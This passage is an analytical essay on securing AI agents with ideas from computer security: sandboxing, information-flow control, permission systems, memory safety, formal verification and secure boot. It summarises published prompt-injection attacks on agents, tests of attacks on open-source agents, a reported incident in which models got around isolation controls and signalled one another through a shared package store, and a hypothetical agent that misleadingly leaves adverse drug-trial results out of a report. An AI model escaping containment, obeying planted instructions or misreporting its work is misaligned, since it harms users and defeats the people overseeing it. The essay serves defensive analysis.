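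A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and ends up using it for another. Access controls don't stop it, because it has permission for everything it does. An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy, since it acts with its user's authority but may follow instructions in text written by a stranger. David C was referring to this danger when he called models inherently confusable.

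Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, used a proxy that allowed traffic only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. A malicious file got the agent to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service, and the proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now describes an entry on a list of approved addresses as a grant of capability, because it permits everything that anyone can do at that address. The repaired proxy also rejects any request that doesn't carry the session token issued to Cowork's own virtual machine. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a similar gap in an agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change.

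Information-flow control follows data after a program has gained access to it. Suppose Dana's agent reads a letter from her clinic to find the time of an appointment, then emails her manager to ask for the morning off. The task needs both permissions, so least privilege allows both, yet the diagnosis should not reach the manager. Information-flow control puts labels on data and carries them along. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on *x*, and a program computes *y* from *x*₁ and *x*₂, then

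*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂)

The monitor sends *y* to someone only if the policy lets that person have data with every label in *L*(*y*). The policy doesn't let the manager have medical data, so the monitor blocks the whole email, including the harmless part about the time. Real systems therefore allow exceptions. Declassification releases a specified piece of sensitive data, such as the appointment time. Endorsement lets a program treat a specified piece of untrusted data as trusted for one purpose, as RANDORI did with the contents of the bill.

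### Agents compared with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues, who compare the model to a user and the runtime to a kernel, extend the comparison to other parts of an agent. In their table, skills correspond to programs, the context (the model's current input text) to memory, files to storage, the message gateway to the network, and timed jobs to the scheduler.

Some of these pairs are hardly analogies, since an agent's files are already in the computer's storage. Others, such as programs and skills, are looser. A program carries out the steps its author wrote, but a skill usually only describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the tools at run time. The same skill can lead to different tool calls in different contexts, so nobody can work out what permissions it needs by reading it, though they might be able to for a program.

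Pirch and colleagues consider sandboxing and network filtering ready to use, since both act on ordinary files and connections. Other mechanisms need adapting. An operating system gives each process its own memory, so one program cannot read another's intermediate results, but all the tools in an agent's session write into one shared context. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context containing only the data it needs. They also suggest that skills declare their permissions, as phone apps do, and that logs be stored where the agent cannot alter them. Write-xor-execute memory has no reliable equivalent inside a model, so they recommend enforcing policy outside it.

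They tested 16 attack scenarios on four open-source agents. OpenClaw, the original, had accumulated over 100 published vulnerabilities in its first five months. IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritizes security, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. The attacker could either send the agent messages or supply a malicious skill. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden event happened, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

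Each cell shows the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to the agent. Some attacks did not apply because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

| Mechanism that should stop the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tool interface | 2/2 | 0/1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 6/7 |
| Process isolation | 5/5 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 16/18 |
| Sandboxing | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 | 7/20 |
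| Network filtering | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Protected logs | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 2/2 | 5/6 |
| Total | 16/16 | 7/12 | 7/15 | 11/16 | 41/59 |

The sandboxing results are the best evidence that a conventional defence works when placed around a model. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and failed all five tests. The other three agents ran with sandboxes and failed 2 of 15 tests in total, and Pirch and colleagues attribute both failures to minor mistakes.

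None of the four agents deliberately implements process isolation, so the high numbers for it reflect attacks on systems without it. Nobody has yet tested whether the proposed version would work. All four agents let one user obtain another user's data, which a runtime could prevent by keeping separate files and sessions for each user, as multi-user computers have long done. Keeping one tool's output from influencing the next is harder, because the model usually needs that output to continue the task.

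These tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues switched to GPT-5.5, successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6, but those on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results better than the OpenClaw results. But they had not adapted the OpenClaw attacks to the new model, so 5 is probably too low. In one IronClaw test, the runtime let GPT-5.5 retrieve another user's secret, which stayed hidden only because the model blanked it out in its reply.

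### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from eleven published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. It then identifies the security principles each product violated, and most violated more than one.

| Principle violated | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app sent a user's conversations to an attacker's server |
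| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a coding agent, could make its whole file system public |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without checking it for control codes |
| Protection of the trusted computing base | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit the settings that limited it |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page talked an agent into running a harmful command |

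The paper's attack descriptions mention three violations that its table omits. Counting them would bring the totals to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for the trusted computing base.

The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is less informative than it looks. The paper counts a violation whenever an agent accepts instructions from an unknown origin, which happens in nearly every prompt injection. Ten of the eleven attacks also come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the companion paper with Christodorescu and colleagues. The table shows that these principles can describe varied failures, but not how often each kind occurs.

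Describing a failure is also easier than preventing it. Amp's problem can be solved conventionally, by making the settings file read-only for the agent. The Copilot attack is harder to prevent because it hid private data in a link that the user then clicked, and nobody can list every safe web address in advance. The paper describes its proposed defences against this attack as incomplete.

### A task that nobody fixed in advance

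A phone's permission system depends on each app having a job that is known in advance, whereas an agent's job changes with each user request. An Android app usually does one job, its developer declares the permissions for that job, and other people can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks a browser agent to comment "we're done" on GitLab issue 745. The right policy lets the agent do only two things on GitLab: open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before hearing the request. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By now the agent has read text from the page, some of which an attacker may have written. Clearing the context before choosing the new permissions would be safe, but it would also erase what the agent had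 learned. Updating the policy safely without clearing the context is an open problem.

One response to prompt injection is to give up on general-purpose agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper offers six ways to do this and applies them to ten applications.

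The most restrictive pattern is the action-selector. A customer service agent picks from a fixed list of actions, such as linking to the customer's last order or to the password settings, and never receives the result, so text in the result cannot influence it. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer. An agent looking for invoices, for example, might get a yes or no for each file. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. Context minimisation protects against a hostile user. If a customer adds a demand for a huge discount to a request for a car quote, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

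The remaining three patterns (plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute) separate planning from untrusted text, as CaMeL does. On their own, they still let planted text alter the contents of an email the user asked for.

These designs work because the designer knows the agent's task in advance. The designer of an invoice-finder can set its permissions once, so the reasoning behind Android's permissions applies again. But the invoice-finder can only find invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models.

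### Policies that begin in English

A reference monitor needs rules about definite actions, such as "this process may not write to that folder", but the rules people want for agents are more like "do not share sensitive data". Whether data is sensitive depends on the circumstances, and formal policy languages cannot express that dependence.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests automatically translating natural-language instructions into a formal policy. The translation is correct if the policy permits and refuses the same actions as the instruction in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the instruction is ambiguous, so any automatic check gives only a probable answer. Existing systems typically have a language model write the policy and don't validate it. A monitor can then enforce the policy perfectly and still allow something the user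 meant to forbid.

Rules are also hard to apply to an agent that works by clicking on a screen. The ceLLMate system, described by Christodorescu and colleagues, avoids this problem for browser agents by checking the messages the browser sends to websites. A message that posts a comment looks different from one that deletes a project, whatever the agent clicked. This is a good solution for websites, but an agent may also use a shell, a desktop program and a dozen online services, each of which needs its own suitable checkpoint.

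Developers can leave hard decisions to the user, but Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Adding a sandbox cut requests by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed inside the sandbox.

Asking users doesn't help if the attacker has already fooled them. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send out login details. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have helped.

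### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

A language model used as the monitor can understand a rule such as "do not share sensitive data". However, Christodorescu and colleagues object that if it correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can still exploit the other 1%.

A defense can be sound even if it could fail by chance. An attacker could guess a 128-bit message authentication code by luck, but the chance is 1 in 2¹²⁸ whatever code they try, and cryptographers have good reasons to think that no practical computation does much better than guessing. The monitor's 99% is more like the error rate of a checksum, which means little once an attacker chooses the input. The monitor is therefore vulnerable to chosen inputs, as is the model it is supposed to watch.

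A monitor of this kind can still be worth having. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a model to decide which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of cases where the agent does more than the user wanted. That prevents many accidents, but something more dependable still needs to limit the damage from the other 17%.

### Labels that end up on everything

Information-flow control is harder to apply to a model than to an ordinary program, where an engineer can see which variables contributed to a result. A model computes each output from its whole context, and nobody can yet establish which parts of the context mattered, so the only safe assumption is that all of them did.

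Suppose Dana's agent has read her clinic letter, her bank statement and a public train timetable, and she asks it to send Priya the time of the next train. A program that copied one line of the timetable would produce text labeled "public", but the model's output gets the labels "medical", "financial" and "public", so the monitor blocks the message. Researchers call this buildup of labels "label explosion". After a day's work, every output carries every label, and the monitor has to either block nearly everything or ignore the labels.

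*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* outlines three lines of research that might help. Labels could record how much information the output carries about each input, rather than only whether it carries any. Researchers could remove an input, run the model again and see whether its action changes. They could also try to trace the flow of information through the model's internal workings. All three would probably produce estimates, which an attacker could try to distort. Designs like CaMeL avoid much of the problem by keeping the data out of the planning model, so that an ordinary interpreter handles the labels. But if a quarantined model reads three documents at once, its output still carries the labels of all three.

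### Whether capable models will break out

Even a well-chosen policy is useless if the agent can defeat the software that enforces it. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green weighs the arguments over whether capable models will do so. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models in the Hugging Face break-in got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at both companies.

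*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the controls had not followed the principles. They restricted direct connections but left an indirect route through a shared service, so mediation was incomplete. The same service let supposedly isolated agents communicate, which violated secure information flow. It also gave them broader network access than their tasks required. The paper concludes that the incident shows the need for better containment, not that containment is hopeless.

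This diagnosis is convincing, but it would fit almost any escape, because if complete mediation means no unchecked route exists, every escape proves that mediation was incomplete. The disagreement is about whether engineers can find all the routes before the models do. The paper concedes that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

Computer security offers two reasons for trusting a sandbox, and they transfer differently to AI models. The first is its design. A kernel is meant to withstand any sequence of requests from a hostile process, so if it is correct, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference. This argument applies to a highly capable model as well as to a simple virus. The second reason is that sandboxes have a good record in use, even though real kernels contain bugs. That record partly reflects how much skilled labour it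 took to find and exploit a bug. If models can do this work easily, past success is weaker evidence that a sandbox will hold, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

Isolation also leaves open the channels that an agent needs for its job. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that these changed other agents' behavior. Personal agents share email, chat and documents in much the same way, so a malicious instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm without breaching any sandbox. Dana's company could stop this by forbidding its agents to read email, but reading email is one of the main things it wants them to do.

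The paper's stronger argument is that explicit policies are easier to improve than models. People can read a policy's rules and analyse them without relying only on tests of known attacks. If they tighten the policy by removing some permitted actions, everything it already forbade stays forbidden. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee. The argument assumes that the enforcement software works and stays the same, and it covers only which actions the policy permits. Tightening isolation can weaken other defences, as Anthropic found when the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent.

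### Harm from permitted actions

Access control determines which actions are allowed, but an allowed action can still do harm. Suppose a company has an agent analyse the results of a drug trial. The agent is allowed to read the data, run calculations and write a report. Through a mistake or because of a misaligned objective, it leaves out the patients who reacted badly and reports that the drug is safe. Access control would not prevent this, because the agent opened only the files it needed and sent the report to the right people. Nor would it prevent a chatbot from giving bad medical or legal advice.

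*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this limit and leaves invented facts, flattery and deception by models out of its scope. Ordinary access control has the same limit, since an operating system doesn't check whether a tax program calculates correctly. This is less of a problem for the tax program because its rules are fixed and its makers can test them separately. Users often rely on agents for work that nobody has specified precisely enough to test that way.

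Tighter permissions would not have helped in the drug trial, because the agent's job was to write the report. Information-flow labels could show that the report drew on an untrusted web page, which would be a reason for caution, but they could not show whether the report's conclusion was true. The company could require a statistician to approve the report before anyone acts on it. A monitor can enforce that rule reliably, but the patients' safety then depends on whether the statistician notices who is missing.

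## Memory safety and guarantees by construction

Memory safety removes one class of fault altogether, whereas access control limits the damage a faulty program can do. Some AI researchers see memory safety as a model for their own field.

### Errors of place and errors of time

A program makes a spatial error when it accesses memory outside the region it is allowed to use, and a temporal error when it accesses memory it is no longer allowed to use.

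*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a spatial error in the language C. A programmer creates an array of 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99, and then writes a 7 into slot 100. That slot doesn't exist, but C doesn't check, so the 7 overwrites whatever comes next in memory. In this example, it overwrites a variable called `target`, which accidentally changes from 5 to 7. A buffer overflow is the same error when an attacker chooses what to write.

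A temporal error uses the right memory at the wrong time:

```
char *name = malloc(20);       // borrow 20 bytes
strcpy(name, "Okafor");
free(name);                    // give them back
char *password = malloc(20);   // often gets the same 20 bytes
strcpy(password, "tulip-4471");
printf("%s", name);            // may print the password
```

The last line was harmless when `name` still referred to Okafor's name. After the call to `free`, those bytes can belong to anyone.

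### How Rust rules them out

Rust is a programming language whose compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that might contain a temporal error. Every value has one owner. When the owner is finished with it, Rust frees the memory. In this fragment, `drop` takes over the string and frees it:

```
let name = String::from("Okafor");
drop(name);
println!("{}", name);
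```

The compiler reports an error at the third line, because `name` no longer owns anything, and does not produce a program. Other code may borrow a value through a reference, but the compiler requires every reference to end before the value does. Spatial errors are harder to detect in advance, so Rust compares each array index with the array's length while the program runs and stops the program if the index is too large. The crash is still a bug, but it prevents an attacker from writing to neighbouring memory.

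Memory safety guarantees depend on "memory error" having one exact meaning for every program. Reading freed memory is an error in a game, a tax program and a pacemaker, so the compiler needs no information about what the program is for.

It also depends on local checks. Each function has a signature that states what the function takes ownership of, what it only borrows, and how long its references last. The compiler checks the function's body against its signature, then checks every caller against the signature without looking at the body again. If each function passes, so does the whole program, even if it has five million lines.

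Some code cannot pass the compiler's safety checks, such as code that accesses hardware directly or calls a library written in C. Programmers mark these parts with the word `unsafe` and take responsibility for them. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the unsafe share of Android's Rust code at about 4%. Programmers usually wrap an unsafe part in an ordinary interface, so a reviewer can check it by reading one module. The guarantee for the rest of the program holds only if those modules are correct.

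### What happened on Android

Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities fell too, so an increase in other bugs doesn't fully explain the lower share. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) counted 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and Google later projected 36 for 2024.

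Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that old code gets safer as people find its bugs, so most vulnerabilities are in new code. If the average vulnerability survives for λ years, the fraction left after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ)

When vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code retains e⁻², or about 14%, of its original vulnerabilities, which makes it 7.4 times safer than new code. The Android team therefore wrote new code in safe languages and left most of the old code alone, and the total number of vulnerabilities fell.

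Google warned in 2022 that this correlation was not necessarily causation, and it was also improving its older code over the same years. Comparing languages gives stronger evidence. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which engineers had found one potential memory vulnerability, an overflow in unsafe code that they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for C and C++. An estimate based on one bug is rough, and people have had less time to search the Rust code, but the true rate would have to be 5,000 times higher to match that of C and C++.

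The safer language also took less work to use. Engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

### The argument for AI

Williams-King and colleagues argue that people defended C and C++ programs for decades by blocking one attack after another, while attackers kept finding new ones. In their view, the lasting solutions were to change the language or prove the code correct. They compare the piecemeal defenses to the way developers now train models to resist each new jailbreak. The paper concludes that AI safety needs designs that are secure from the start, and that formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system) are essential where a failure could be catastrophic.

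Google gives a similar history. It describes patching, mitigations such as control-flow integrity, and hunting for bugs by feeding programs random input as three earlier generations of defence, and says that none reduced risk to an acceptable level.

Part of the conclusion needs no analogy. Writing an agent's runtime in Rust will greatly reduce memory errors, which is worth doing because the runtime handles files from strangers. Google has replaced the parts of the Chromium browser that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, and agents read the same kinds of file. A malicious image would be much less likely to take over a Rust runtime. A sentence hidden in the same image could still misdirect the model, because the runtime would correctly treat it as text. Translating an agent into Rust would also leave in place the shared context that Pirch and colleagues criticised.

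The rest of the argument is about the model. As advice to look for a safer design, it easily meets Bartha's standard for an idea worth trying. But it gives us reason to expect that whole classes of harmful behaviour can be made impossible only if the facts that make Rust work also hold for a learned model.

### What would count as a violation

A memory error is a fact about a single access, whereas the harm in a model's answer also depends on who uses it and why. A table of the lethal doses of common painkillers is useful to a nurse, to a parent deciding which pills to lock away, and to a poisoner. The tokens are identical in each case, so no definition that looks only at the output can separate the harmful answer from the helpful ones.

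Logic bugs in ordinary software resemble harmful model outputs much more closely than memory errors do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. For example, a shop might let customers apply the same voucher twice. Logic bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect, because the rules exist only in the developers' heads, and Rust does not prevent them. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors, and no language rules out these other vulnerabilities as a class.

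The success this argument relies on came from the one large class of bug with a universal definition. That seriously weakens the argument, and I think it is fatal to the strongest form.

 Exact rules are available for narrower matters, such as the form of the recruitment system's scores, but not for whether a score is fair.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Two memory-safe functions remain memory safe when one calls the other, but a model's harmless answers can be harmful in combination. Someone could ask a model separately for code that lists every file on a computer, code that encrypts a file, and a page that takes payments. Each request has ordinary uses, but together the answers make up most of a ransomware kit. The agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied had the same problem with control flow. Each agent kept to its plan, but the group still leaked data.

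Nothing inside a neural network corresponds to a function with a signature. Nobody can certify the network as harmless one layer at a time, because harmfulness isn't a property of individual layers.

In an otherwise checked agent, the closest match to an `unsafe` block is the whole model, because the model has no small marked region that needs special care. A reviewer can read an unsafe block and confirm that it does what its wrapper assumes, but nobody can do this with billions of weights. The wrapper therefore has to be safe whatever the model does, which is the purpose of a reference monitor.

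### Certified robustness

Some mathematical properties of individual layers carry over to the whole network. If each layer can at most double the distance between two inputs, a network of 20 layers can multiply it by at most 2²⁰, or about a million. This bound is correct but almost useless, because it still allows a tiny change in the input to cause an enormous change in the output.

Randomised smoothing gets a better bound by ignoring the network's insides. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. Start with any image classifier, add random noise to the image many times, and answer with the class that the classifier returns most often. Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*₁ the probability of the most common class and *p*₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

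*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and those two probabilities, *R* is 0.64. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a large sample of noisy copies, so the certificate comes with a small, known chance of error.

This is a guarantee about learned behaviour, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The inseparability theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem concerns what training examples can certify, and this certificate comes from the mathematics of the noise. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes of photograph, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022.

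A change of size 0.5 is very small, though. Spread evenly over a standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it alters each value by about a third of a brightness level out of 255. Methods that analyse the weights directly are more limited in scale. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, describes the best-verified networks as orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models.

Certified robustness can be defined exactly because it replaces "harmful" with "different from the answer to a nearby input". This works for a photograph with a few altered pixels, but much less well for a CV, where one added sentence is a large change by most measures and an honest sentence about a new qualification should change the score. A certificate also guarantees that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs even when that answer is wrong.

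### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious route to guarantees. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

In a toy example of how the components fit together, a learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a water tank 100 cm deep.

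- World model: each minute, the level rises by at most 3 cm if the valve is open, and does not rise if it is closed.
- Specification: the level never exceeds 100 cm.
- Proof: this would be hard for the controller's network alone, so an engineer adds a line of code that keeps the valve closed whenever the level is above 97 cm. If the level is 97 cm or less, it can reach at most 100 cm in the next minute. If it is higher, the valve is closed and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 cm therefore stays there.

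The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds for every network, including a malicious one. But the floor could still flood if it rains, a valve sticks or a sensor reads 5 cm too low, because any of these would make the world model false.

Critics focus on that weakness. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, since someone must show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that existing DNA synthesisers come with no proof that they cannot make smallpox, and existing drones come with no proof that they cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson argues that we should be able to name some if they were remotely practical.

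*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's supporters, answers these critics. A reader of the post asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, which is a harder case than a drone. A co-author of the proposal, commenting on the same post, blamed similar scepticism in 1979 for setting computer science back by decades. Rust gives that complaint some support, because its designers let ease of checking shape the language, but its example doesn't show how to write the specification the reader asked about.

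The critics are right about general-purpose assistants, because a world model for a chatbot that advises patients would have to cover the human body and how people act on the advice, whereas one for the water tank takes one line. The proposal looks much more promising for narrow systems with well-understood physics, where engineers already use models of this kind.

The proposal has attracted funding and effort. The EA Crux Project, another wiki, reports that ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to a programme led by Dalrymple. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof checker Lean, reports that a foundation associated with Max Tegmark, another co-author, joined an effort to verify the messaging app Signal. That effort applies proof to ordinary software, where it has advanced most.

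### Proofs that AI systems write

Proofs about software used to take too much work for almost everyone. *PROMISE* (2026) gives the example of CertiKOS, an operating system kernel of fewer than 7,000 lines that needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof. A verified file system took several researchers about a year and a half, according to *FM-Agent* (2026).

AI systems now write such proofs. A proof checker, which is an ordinary program, confirms every step, so it doesn't matter that a language model wrote them or that nobody will read them. Lean FRO reports that a project to verify the borrow checker of the Move language, which enforces rules much like Rust's, took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it.

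In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random input to see whether it crashes. Claude's task was to go further and prove that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 entry points into the libraries and holds for a mathematical model of Linux and one kind of processor.

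A month later, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had written more than three million lines of Lean proof covering Signal's central cryptography, down to the processor instructions.

Agents still fail on some large projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects with the specifications already written and asked them to produce both the code and the proofs. The best agent finished 27. Given the pace of progress over the past year, agents will probably finish more soon.

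### Knowing what to prove

Anthropic's project needed almost no work on its specification, because no library should crash or misuse memory. Claude could therefore start proving at once. Most properties that people care about have to be written down first. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence supports their claim.

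The compression program lean-zip shows how a true theorem can leave out part of what a program is meant to do. One of its main theorems, quoted in *Who Watches the Watchers*, is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In the verified part of the code, 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory vulnerabilities. But a "compressor" that left its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller.

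People usually notice when a specification is too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck. When a specification is too weak, the proof still goes through, so the mistake is easier to miss.

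In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems make this second mistake. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports. In one report, a plotting library cut off parts of a histogram because it drew the frame too small. Their specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, a frame that was far too large would pass.

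| What Claude Opus 4.8 had to work with | Bugs fixed, judged by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 85.0% |
| A specification it wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| A correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped the model partly by showing it which code to change, but most of the gain remained after Ma and colleagues controlled for that. The model got no clear benefit from writing its own specification. In a separate test of specification-writing, only 56% of the specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. The auditors were also language models, so this figure is an estimate.

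Ma and colleagues had a great advantage in writing the correct versions, because they could consult the fix that human programmers had already made. Nobody has a comparable reference for "this model does not manipulate people". Even experts working from a published standard can make mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026), in a dispute with the company Cryspen, alleges that Cryspen's formal specification of a new encryption standard computes a different function from the standard, and has done so since the specification's first version in 2024.

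Making proofs easier to produce therefore does little for the model's own behaviour until someone can state exactly what the model must not do. Monitors have the same difficulty with policies written in English. Easier proofs could do a lot for the runtime. Garby and colleagues found a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that can let an unchanged variable reveal a bank balance. This violates the exact rule that if two runs differ only in private data, an outsider must see the same thing in both. An attempt to prove that the interpreter follows this rule would have failed at the faulty label. The interpreter is a fairly small piece of ordinary software, and agents have already verified much larger programs.

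## Secure boot and chains of trust

A proof about CaMeL's interpreter would not apply to an agent running a different version of it. Secure boot prevents this kind of mismatch on ordinary computers. Each time a machine starts, it checks that every program it loads is the one its maker approved.

### How a phone checks itself at start-up

Secure boot depends on digital signatures. The maker has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the maker computes the file's hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if any bit of the file changes, then combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature fits a file, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The phone stores only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds nothing useful for signing.

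1. The factory writes a small start-up program and the maker's public key into the processor, in a form that nobody can change afterwards.
2. When the power comes on, the processor runs this program. It reads the next program, the bootloader, from storage and checks its signature. If the check fails, the phone stops.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system's kernel in the same way and then runs it.
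4. The kernel checks drivers and other system programs before loading them.

The argument that secure boot works goes step by step, like Abadi's proof. The first program to run is the approved one because it is stored in the processor, where nobody can rewrite it. Each approved stage runs the next stage only if that next stage has a valid signature, so the next stage is approved too. The argument assumes that no stage has a bug that skips the check, that the private key stays secret, and that nobody can forge a signature.

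A bank that deals with the phone over the internet cannot watch these checks. Attestation gives it evidence of what the phone loaded. A security chip keeps a number *R*, and before each stage runs, the previous stage sends the chip the new stage's hash, *h*. The chip then replaces *R* with

H(*R* ‖ *h*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Software can add to this record but cannot reset it while the phone is running, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the evidence of its own loading. When the bank wants proof, it sends a fresh random number. The chip signs *R* together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the bank compares *R* with the value that the approved software would produce. The random number stops an attacker from replaying yesterday's answer.

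### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the key's owner signed the code, not that the code is good. If a phone maker signs a kernel with a buffer overflow, every phone will load that kernel and correctly attest that it is running it. An old kernel with a known vulnerability also keeps its valid signature, so makers usually add a counter that rejects outdated versions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same point to signed documentation that an agent might read, arguing that authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness" and so shouldn't confer trust automatically.

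The proof also applies only to the moment of loading. The attack on the median function took over a running program without altering any file, so a machine attacked this way would still pass every signature check.

The assumption that nobody can forge a signature rests on mathematics that might be weaker than cryptographers think. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, though the attack affected no production system. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate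 from Anthropic research* (2026).

The joint statement names no algorithm, so it gives no reason to think that anyone can forge the signatures on a phone's kernel or a model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. But a chain of signatures can fail all at once, because someone who could forge the maker's signature could replace every stage after the first and every check would still pass. Publishers can re-sign a model file with a better algorithm in an afternoon, but a processor that can check only the old kind of signature may need replacing.

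### Signed models and attested servers

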